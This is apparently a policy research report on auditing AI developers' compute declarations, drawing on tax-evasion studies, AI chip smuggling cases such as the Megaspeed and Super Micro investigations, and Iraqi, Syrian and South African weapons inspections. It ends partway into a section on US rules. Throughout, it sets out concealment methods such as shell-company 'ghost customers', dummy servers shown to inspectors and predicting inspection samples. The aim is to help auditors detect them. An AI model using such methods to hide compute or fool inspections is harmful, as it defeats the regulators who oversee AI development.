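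Carrillo, Pomeranz, Singhal and Dave Donaldson studied such invoices in *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (2023). They began with companies that Ecuador's tax authority had identified as ghosts and looked for their customers in the tax records. About 5% of firms used ghost invoices in a given year, and the invoices made up 14% of those firms' purchases. Large firms and firms with rich owners used them more than others. Many invoices were for amounts just below the level at which a payment had to go through the banking system, so there was often no bank record to contradict them. The authority recovered a substantial amount of tax by pursuing the ghosts' customers, who had assets, instead of the ghosts.

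A developer hiding a training run would need a ghost customer more than the ghost suppliers that tax evaders use to exaggerate their purchases, because it has to overstate how much of its chips' time went to other uses. Marlow could set up a shell company, declare that it rented the shell 50 million GPU-hours, and have the shell confirm the figure in writing. The confirmation would match Marlow's declaration exactly, and the hours would be enough for seven hidden training runs at the EU's threshold.

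Matching the records more carefully wouldn't expose this, so the auditor would have to ask whether the customer could have used so much compute. That means checking whether it has engineers, sells anything that needs AI, and exchanged data with the chips. Bank records would also help, because they could show where a shell company got the money to pay a $100 million bill.

### Cui's objection

The legal scholar Wei Cui argued in *Taxation Without Information* (2018) that economists overrate third-party information, and denied that governments' access to it explains the success of modern taxation. Cui argues that tax systems succeed because business firms are pro-social and encourage compliance, and that VAT doesn't really involve third-party reporting. Lederman summarises the argument in *New Paper on Tax Enforcement and Corporate Malfeasance*.

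Lederman, a tax law professor, is a party to the dispute and wrote a reply with the lawyer Joe Dugan. They argue that third-party reporting is generally very effective and that VAT does involve it, with more and more countries collecting the data digitally in real time. They also reject the idea that firms are naturally pro-social. Large firms comply better than small ones, as Cui accepts, but Lederman and Dugan attribute this to closer regulation and to the greater risk that someone will talk when more people have to keep a fraud secret.

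The experiments partly support Cui. Chile's tax authority didn't hold most of the records that seem to have deterred evasion, Ecuador's held such records and collected little, and Costa Rica's raised more money without any new information. But goodwill doesn't easily explain why the same Chilean firm, after receiving a letter, declared more sales to consumers but hardly changed its reported sales to other firms, or why Danes evaded tax on one kind of income but almost none on another. Third-party records do seem to reduce evasion, provided the taxpayer expects somebody to read and act on them.

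It would be risky to rely on large developers to declare their compute honestly with little checking, though they might do so if Cui is right about firms. In Uganda, the largest firms misreported to their own advantage by much larger amounts than other firms, which Almunia and colleagues take as a sign of sophistication. The amounts are measured in money rather than as a share of sales, so the difference may partly reflect the firms' size.

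### Where AI developers differ from taxpayers

False alarms are easier for the auditor to handle because only a few companies train the largest AI models. Uganda's tax authority couldn't investigate millions of mismatches, but a regulator with ten developers, each renting from five suppliers, would have 600 monthly comparisons a year and could follow up every large mismatch. It could also audit all ten developers every year instead of relying on letters that hint at an audit.

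Having so few companies makes statistical comparisons less reliable, though. The average Ugandan seller in the study dealt with 37 buyers, enough to show whose figures were usually wrong. A cloud company might have only two or three frontier developers as customers. If its count differs from one developer's by 3%, the auditor has too few other customers to tell whether the cloud company's meter is at fault. A technical test of the meter would be more useful than comparing its counts with other customers' records.

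Unlike most of the Chilean and Ugandan firms, developers also have professional accountants and annual audits. Developers should therefore make fewer careless mistakes, so an unexplained mismatch should be more suspicious than in Uganda. But their accountants could also keep an offsetting entry consistent across every ledger, which many small firms would find difficult.

The biggest difference is that a tax office can tolerate more error than a regulator checking compute declarations. A tax office that loses 1% of wage income to misreporting has done very well, because it still collects tax on the other 99%. For a developer with a million H100s, a 1% error could hide a training run at California's threshold. Even the 0.3% evasion rate that the Danish study found for income reported by third parties would leave room for three runs at the EU's threshold.

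## Chip sales records and physical counts in export enforcement

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Anyone who evades the restriction has to hide the chips' destination from sellers, customs officers and inspectors, so enforcement cases test how well chip records reveal hidden chips. A developer with an undeclared cluster would have a similar task, since somebody would have sold it the chips.

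### Where Nvidia bills and where it ships

Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18% of the total, to Singapore, based on where it sent the invoices. The company said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that shipments there came to less than 2% of its revenue. In February 2025, a Singapore minister said that goods physically delivered to the country made up less than 1%, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

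Even at 2%, at least $21 billion of the goods billed to Singapore went elsewhere. That is more than 500,000 chips at $40,000 each, the price assumed for the invented developer Marlow. An outsider who used the revenue table to locate these chips would place them all in the wrong country.

This may be legitimate. An American cloud company can buy through a Singapore subsidiary and have the servers sent to Texas. Nvidia now groups its revenue by where the customer is headquartered, so it counts such a purchase as American. The new method better indicates who controls the chips, but it doesn't show where they are.

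An auditor would need the delivery address and the end user for every order. The seller can confirm the address from shipping papers, but it usually knows the end user only from what the buyer declared.

### Megaspeed's imports

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, since 2023 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). American authorities allege that it diverted advanced chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

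US officials noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed imported did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware. This was a simple check of import records against floor space and power. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*.

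When Nvidia made its own checks, its staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in Megaspeed's data centres, according to Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses, but would not say whether the chips stored there made up the difference. In November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the chips were where they should be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them.

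Other records later contradicted parts of Nvidia's account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that the count Nvidia gave officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through partners was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Malaysian trade records also showed that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's ban. The Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to send replacement parts, but 17,544 chips seems too many for repairs, as it is more than an eighth of everything Megaspeed reportedly acquired.

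The absence of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's count doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them. Nvidia has its own invoices, but a server manufacturer or reseller holds the invoice for the next sale. A compute auditor who relied on the chip maker's customer list could make the same kind of error. In a year, 50,000 H100s could perform six training runs at California's threshold.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them and will normally not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported its imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. About two years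 after the American inquiry began, there is still no public account of where all the chips are.

### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California server manufacturer, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). On paper, the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, but prosecutors allege that the group then sent them on to Chinese customers.

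In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer went to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China, and the officer was shown dummies. Constantin (2026) reports that the group allegedly put serial numbers on the dummies and falsified records (*Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). If so, the sales documents and the physical count matched but were both wrong. The contrary evidence included surveillance footage, which the Justice Department says shows two men preparing the dummies.

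One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The third defendant has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

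The alleged scheme had lasted about 29 months when prosecutors brought charges, somewhat longer than the two-year median the ACFE found for financial statement fraud.

### Singapore's 917 servers

Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of Aperia, a group of local technology companies, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the servers went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia.

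Police also allege that two other companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). If those sales took place, they contradict the statement that Aperia would use the servers itself. A supplier would not have seen the contradiction in its own invoices, because the sales would appear only in the invoices between Aperia and its customers. At eight chips each, 917 servers would hold 7,336 chips. If they were H100s, they could perform about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, a little under California's threshold.

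Singapore brought its first charges in February 2025, 15 months after the earliest alleged false statement. By November 2026 it had charged five people and six companies.

Investigators still had trouble tracing the servers beyond Malaysia. According to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, police could not rely on the companies' declarations and had to compare them with records in the countries the servers came from and went to. Police asked for information about Super Micro, which the ministry says gave only limited cooperation. Singapore has repeatedly asked American authorities for help since July 2025.

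### Counting chips by sample

Sellers sometimes check their customers' stock themselves. In 2024, Nvidia reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that buyers in Southeast Asia still had their servers (Fortune, 2025). Government inspections are rarer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) finds them effective but so costly that they are better suited to high-risk exports than to routine use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, has a small budget and outdated technology.

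Inspectors don't have to examine every server. If they choose servers at random from the list of those that should be there:

**Chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (share still present)^(number checked)**

Marlow's 100,000 owned chips fill 12,500 servers. Suppose it secretly moved some of them to an undeclared site for a year. A training run at the EU's threshold would need 800 chips (100 servers), and one at California's would need 8,000 chips (1,000 servers).

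| Servers moved | 50 checked | 100 checked | 370 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.8%) | 33% | 55% | 95% |
| 1,000 (8%) | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An inspector could therefore detect the larger move by checking 50 servers, and would have a 95% chance of detecting the smaller one by checking 370, or 3% of the fleet. For a given share of chips moved, the chance of detection depends much more on the number of servers checked than on the size of the fleet. But at a developer with a million chips, 800 chips would be only 0.08% of the total, and the inspector would have to check about 3,700 servers for the same chance.

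These odds hold only if Marlow can't predict the sample. If it gets the list a week early, it can bring the chosen servers back. If inspectors visit its sites on different days, it can show them the same server twice. An honest company will have a few servers away for repair, so the inspector needs to confirm each absence with the repairer before drawing any conclusion.

The inspector also has to confirm that each server is the right one. A serial number on a label is weak evidence, as the alleged dummies in the Super Micro case illustrate. A more reliable check is to switch the server on and have each chip answer a random challenge using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, which a label or an empty case can't do. However, servers boxed in a warehouse have to be unpacked and powered first, which makes counting them much slower.

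Even a perfect count shows only that the chips were present that day. Tom's Hardware describes earlier cases in which smugglers removed the processors from servers after an inspection. Suppose Marlow moves its servers away for a 90-day run, and inspectors would certainly notice if they visited during that time. One surprise visit on a random day of the year would have a 25% chance of catching the move, and four visits on independently chosen days would raise that to 68%.

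To find chips that were never declared, the inspector would have to sample serial numbers from the manufacturer's list and ask who now holds each chip.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence rule

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring the chips. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed into BIS audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The announcement came weeks after new American rules on remote access to chips.

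Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software as "opt-in", but by early November 2026 the company was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The software also monitors the health of GPU systems and uses cryptography to verify that the chips are genuine and intact (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

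Regular reports from a working chip can help show where it is between inspections. Avellar recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem closer. The method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is where many of Megaspeed's were said to be.

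Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone is reported to have acquired. Even if all 100,000 were GB200s, they would be only about 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The new requirement should increase coverage, and some customers may welcome it. An executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if doing so helped get approval to buy chips.

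The bigger gap for compute declarations is that the requirement doesn't apply to American cloud companies, which supply most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It also can't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A chip's location doesn't show which company rented it or what it computed.

When a chip stops reporting, it is hard for an auditor to tell why, since the chip may be broken, switched off, disconnected or in another country. If the auditor counted the hours after the chip's last report as training until the owner accounted for them, developers would have a reason to keep their chips connected.

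Nvidia sells the chips, which affects how far an auditor should trust its summary of the results. It has legal reasons to prevent diversion, but it also loses sales when it cuts a customer off, and its earlier assurances about Megaspeed went beyond what the count supported. It would be better for BIS or an independent auditor to receive the chips' signed replies directly, as financial auditors do with confirmations. Avellar notes that the United States has no system for accrediting outside auditors to do this work.

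### Smuggled chips in a count built from sales

Estimates of how many chips reach China illegally vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had to rely on indirect evidence, and their figure leaves out chips smuggled in other years.

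Criminal cases provide a partial check on Grunewald and Fist's estimate. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to TechPowerUp. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 62,500 chips at $40,000 each. Constantin reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged a California man with sending another $300 million of AI servers to China, or 7,500 chips at that price. If the allegations are true, these two cases alone put the total well above the bottom of the estimated range, even before counting undetected smuggling, although the charges cover several years and the estimate covers one.

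If the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, 10,000 of them, the low estimate, would be enough for one training run at California's threshold in a year, and 140,000, the median estimate, would be enough for 17 such runs. Because 140,000 is only 0.7% of the H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, a regulator could trace 99% of the world's chips to their users and still miss all the smuggled ones.

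Smuggling makes manufacturers' sales records wrong about who holds the chips, but not about the total, because somebody bought each one. A developer that got all its chips through intermediaries would not appear in Nvidia's books, and another company would appear to own more chips than it has. An auditor looking for the developer's cluster might therefore learn more by sampling the stock of resellers and little-known cloud companies than by asking Nvidia what it sold to the developer.

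## Weapons inspections that tested whether a declaration was complete

Arms inspectors have often had to judge whether a government left anything off its list of weapons and materials. As with a compute declaration, the party under suspicion wrote the list and kept most of the supporting records. In Iraq, inspectors exposed an undeclared biological weapons programme partly by using records from foreign suppliers.

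### Iraq's bacterial growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It set up a Special Commission to check that Iraq complied. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. In August it admitted to some military research, which it later said ten people had carried out.

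Producing anthrax or other bacteria in quantity takes large amounts of growth media, the nutrients in which they multiply. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections. According to the United Nations' *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), former suppliers gave the Commission information about Iraq's large purchases. The Commission learned only in late 1994 that Iraq had imported 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988.

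In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995), the Commission reported that it had found 22 tonnes of the growth media in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had bought the media for hospitals, but by its own figures the hospitals used less than 0.2 tonnes a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted at least 195 years, though the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five. Hospitals normally receive packages of up to a kilogram, because the contents spoil soon after opening, but Iraq's imports had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

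Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. It said the missing 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed the media and the paperwork. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. The health ministry had also continued to buy media in small packages. It bought a few kilograms of two types only months after another state agency had imported 2¼ tonnes of them. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. Officials had also asked health departments in 1992 to sign false receipts, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

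Iraq could forge its own documents but not its suppliers' records. The Commission also checked whether hospitals could have used so much growth media. An auditor might similarly check whether a shell company could have used the GPU-hours it claimed to rent.

| Date in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Iraq submits a new declaration that attributes the media to hospitals |
| April | The Commission reports the missing 17 tonnes and a "high risk" that Iraq used media to make weapons agents |
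| May and June | Iraq refuses to discuss the matter |
| 1 July | Iraq admits producing biological agents, but denies putting them in weapons |
| 4 August | Iraq repeats this position in a written declaration |
| 7 August | General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, leaves for Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq withdraws the declaration and admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
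| 20 August | The Commission takes possession of a large cache of documents |

A second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from June, reports that foreign governments sent the Commission more documents supporting its suspicions during the stalemate. The supplier evidence probably helped prompt the July admission, although Iraq also hoped that the Security Council would lift sanctions. The admission about weapons came only after Kamel's defection. Import records could show that Iraq had the ingredients for far more bacteria than it had declared, but not what it had done with them.

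A third United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from October, reports that Iraq then declared at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison made by a fungus. The Commission had strongly suspected that Iraq invented some figures in its July draft to account for the missing growth media. This was similar to what the companies in Ecuador did when they raised their declared costs to match newly discovered revenue.

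### Missiles, media and what Iraq could not prove

The Commission had much more success with missiles. Iraq had imported 819 from a single supplier, which provided delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. By November 1997 the Commission was satisfied that it had accounted for 817 of them. In 1992 Iraq had claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in secret. The real number was 83, and inspectors later dug up the remains and identified engines from all of them. Iraq had inflated the figure to hide its own production of missile engines.

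For biological weapons, the Commission said in 1999 that it could not draw up a balance because it had no reliable figures for either side. Large quantities of growth media were still unaccounted for. The Commission had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, so the 39 tonnes was not the whole supply. No one could count the bacteria that Iraq said it had poured away.

The new disclosures also showed that the earlier count of chemical weapons was wrong, because Iraq had declared the munitions it used for biological agents as chemical weapons. The captured documents revealed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases by Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment. In 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had claimed. If the document was accurate, up to 6,000 bombs that Iraq had listed as used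 might still have existed.

Iraq argued in August 1998 that the Commission should either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it compliant. The Commission refused because Iraq controlled the most important information.

After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stocks of biological weapons, despite the missing material. Iraq had apparently destroyed its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and said it had no complete records. Soil samples and bomb fragments supported its claim to have destroyed some weapons at the places it named, but could not establish how many. An honest developer that deleted its logs would have the same difficulty proving that it had trained nothing.

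Import records also become less useful once a country can make its own supplies. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to research and produce growth media itself, though the group had no direct evidence that Iraq used them to make anthrax after 1991.

### Two declarations of the same chemical shipment

In Iraq, inspectors had to ask foreign governments for suppliers' records after the sales had been made. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments report their trade in listed chemicals every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which compares the figures from exporting and importing countries.

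The two figures usually disagree. The latest published comparison, from the OPCW (2025), covers 2023 shipments of chemicals on the Convention's second and third lists, which have industrial uses. Of 807 transfers large enough to require declaration, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, involving 89 countries. The rate for 2019 was 71%, or 581 of 817 transfers, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*. The Ugandan tax records disagreed at a similar rate.

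Most of the usual causes of mismatched reports are innocent. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two governments report it in different years. They may also apply different rules to mixtures containing only a little of a listed chemical. An exporter may name the port where the goods change ships instead of their final destination, and a small importer may not know it has to report. According to the World Trade Organization, the Convention's members have adopted guidance to make their reporting methods more alike.

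The results are much better for the first list, which covers chemical weapons agents and their closest precursors. Both countries declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the recipient declared the other. These shipments are few, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance, so they can agree on the details first. A regulator could similarly ask cloud companies and developers to both register each large capacity contract before it starts, with the same chip count and dates.

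Trade declarations help little when a country makes chemical weapons at home. Syria declared its weapons programme in 2013 and then amended the declaration 20 times as inspectors questioned it. The amendments added a production facility, four research facilities, activities involving six chemical agents and a substantial amount of munitions. By the end of 2024 inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised, and they knew that the declaration was incomplete but not how much it left out.

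Bashar al-Assad's government, which the OPCW (2025) accused of continually trying to mislead it, fell in December 2024. Inspectors have since visited more than 20 locations and collected over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). As in Iraq, inspectors obtained much of the evidence only after a political break inside the country.

### South Africa's uranium records

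South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October, it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material. The agency had to work out whether the country had made more highly enriched uranium than it listed.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste with less. The uranium-235 going in should equal the uranium-235 in the product and waste, plus any losses. If too little appears to come out, the operator may have held back some product.

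Small errors matter because there is so much waste. Suppose a plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium into weapons material and leaves almost 100 tonnes of waste. If the operator reports that the waste contains 0.44% uranium-235 when it contains 0.40%, about 40 kilograms of uranium-235 could be missing and the accounts would still balance. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon.

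The IAEA's first calculations showed discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants. The pilot plant mattered more because it had made the weapons material. In 1992 the IAEA welcomed that plant's operating records but did not consider them sufficient. Its team returned four times and went through many thousands of records from periods when the plant was running and when it was shut down.

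By September 1993 the team had substantially reduced the discrepancy, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Technical reports from the plant described chemical losses specific to its gas mixture and building materials. Given the normal uncertainty in such data, the agency thought it reasonable to conclude that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium fed into it.

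The team also used the records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result was consistent with the declaration. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015), operating problems kept the plant's output of weapon-grade uranium below expectations. An outsider who relied on the plant's design figures instead of its records might have accused South Africa of hiding uranium it had never produced.

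The discrepancy at the other plant, which was designed to make low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved in September 1993. The agency had given it lower priority.

This work depended on access that few governments would offer. South Africa let the agency visit every site it asked to see, including closed facilities and places the government had not listed. *在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995, in Chinese) also stresses how much help the team needed to enter closed plants and consult old operating records. The team was also lucky that the records existed. According to a training text from PNNL, an American national laboratory, the plant's staff had broken the rules by keeping 15 years of records, and nobody could have checked the declaration without them.

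Even so, the records had gaps. By the time President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993, officials had destroyed most of its classified documents. They had never recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went to the programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. The agency could still trace the highly enriched uranium, because records of its transfer to the weapons makers and back had survived.

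The result is reassuring partly because South Africa wanted the agency to believe its declaration. The plant's staff wrote the operating records, so a government that wanted to cheat could have altered them. But it would have had to make thousands of documents consistent with one another and with the uranium that inspectors could still measure.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear plants repeat this kind of calculation routinely. Inspectors calculate a balance for each period:

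**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

With perfect measurements and no unrecorded losses, the answer would be zero unless somebody had removed material. Measurements are least adequate at large reprocessing plants, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel in acid to extract its plutonium. Staff estimate the amount of plutonium from the volume and concentration of liquid in tanks, and some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste.

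Suppose a plant handles 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that is plutonium, or 8,000 kilograms.

| One year at an invented reprocessing plant | Plutonium, kg |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 |
| Plus receipts | 8,000 |
| Minus shipments | 7,900 |
| Minus closing stock | 560 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **40** |

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon, so the 40 kilograms unaccounted for could make five. But a 1% error in measuring the year's plutonium is 80 kilograms, enough for ten, so the plant may have lost nothing. Even if the balance had been exactly zero, a measurement error could have hidden a theft of 40 kilograms.

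If 80 kilograms is the standard error, an inspector who wants to limit false alarms to 5% of years can't raise an alarm until about 132 kilograms seem to be missing. A thief would have to take 264 kilograms, enough for 33 weapons, before the inspector had a 95% chance of noticing from the annual balance alone.

Monthly balances help because a 1% error on the roughly 670 kilograms that pass through in a month is only 6.7 kilograms. If the errors are random, they partly cancel and amount to about 23 kilograms over the year. If one faulty instrument reads 1% high every month, they add up to 80 kilograms again. The inspector then sees a steady loss, much as an auditor would if a developer spread a hidden run across the year.

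Inspectors also use seals and cameras, which can show whether anyone opened or moved a container. Without that evidence, a large discrepancy is hard to interpret. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kilograms of plutonium short after 25 years of operation. Officials attributed much of the gap to waste and radioactive decay.

### Countable chips and vanished hours

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium dissolved in acid because, like Iraq's missiles, they are separate items with serial numbers. An inspector who finds 12,499 servers where there should be 12,500 knows that one is missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to train one model across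 many sites.

But a limit on training applies to the use of chips over time, and unused GPU-hours can't be stored, so the balance has no opening or closing stock, only hours available and hours used. Inspectors could check South Africa's books by measuring its uranium and waste, but an auditor checking a developer's March log in June can't measure the computing done in March.

A training run leaves a model behind, but the model's files fit on a few storage drives and are easy to copy and hide. The other traces are records made during the run, such as job logs, network data and electricity readings. If the developer controls all of these records, the auditor has no physical stock to check them against.

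The closest nuclear precedent for calculating the most computing a developer could have done is the estimate of how much the South African pilot plant could have produced. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a register of what their chips did, let inspectors verify it, and then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They call this last step "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying the work.

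Checking a compute declaration requires about the same precision as accounting for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. A 1% error at such a plant could hide ten weapons' worth of plutonium, and a 1% error on a million H100s could hide a training run at California's threshold. But a server's clock is far more accurate than a measurement of plutonium in a tank. Most errors in a compute balance would probably come from missing logs and wrong labels, which developers could reduce by keeping better records.

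Regulators would have to ask for those records in advance, for example by requiring developers and cloud companies to keep job logs and power readings for several years. Inspectors in South Africa, by contrast, had to rely on plant staff having broken a rule.

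## Who can obtain the records

Checking a declaration requires records from the developer, its cloud companies, its chip sellers and its lenders. Any of them may refuse to provide its records unless a law or contract requires it to. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that lets a regulator routinely collect all these records, though several laws cover some of them.

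### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission gets its information from the provider, the company that puts a model on the European market. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold. If the Commission learns of such a model another way, it can designate the model as posing a systemic risk. Under Article 53, it can ask for the technical documentation providers must keep. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk, so a developer that released an open model and understated its compute could avoid both notifying the Commission and keeping the documentation.

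Article 91 goes further and lets the Commission ask a provider for any additional information it needs to assess compliance, if it gives its reasons, specifies what it wants and sets a deadline. A provider that refuses, or gives false or incomplete answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't mention cloud bills or chip invoices, but the Commission could argue that it needs them to check whether a provider should have notified it of a model. The provider could reply that a demand for every bill is excessive.

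Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

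The Commission could miss a hidden training run for two reasons. It can't use Article 91 of the EU AI Act to question a cloud company, chip seller or lender about somebody else's model. The Act also covers only models that reach the European market, so a developer that trains a model and keeps it for internal research might have no duty to notify anyone.

The timing of a notification affects its value as evidence. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify the Commission when they commit chips to a run, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. By then a provider knows how many chips it will use, its expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest the run might take. An auditor could later compare this plan with the cloud bill. The provider would have written the plan before the bill existed, so it could not have adjusted one to fit the other, as the Ecuadorian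 companies did with their costs.

EU energy rules also require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power and energy use every year. At 1,450 watts per H100, that covers any site with at least about 345 of them. A year-long training run at the EU's compute threshold needs about 800, so any European site big enough to host one should be in the database. Its report would not name the customers, however.

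### Data from cloud companies

The Commission could use data from cloud companies to test a declaration without relying on the developer's own figures. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible but see legal and practical obstacles. Their study is outside advice and does not state the Commission's position.

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or persuade other governments to help. The cloud company and the developer may also belong to the same group, as at Google. A developer can also divide its work among several clouds. If it splits a 10^25 FLOP run equally among five suppliers and only the three that operate in Europe answer the Commission, their figures will add up to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold.

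Given these obstacles, Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for data as proof of compliance, and the cloud companies may decline. This would help confirm declared runs but would do little to find undeclared ones, since a developer hiding a run would not ask the supplier that hosted it for data.

People who have seen the records can also come forward. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues would like protection to cover staff at cloud companies as well as at developers. A billing clerk at a cloud company could then report a customer that used far more compute than it had publicly declared.

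### The American order of 2023

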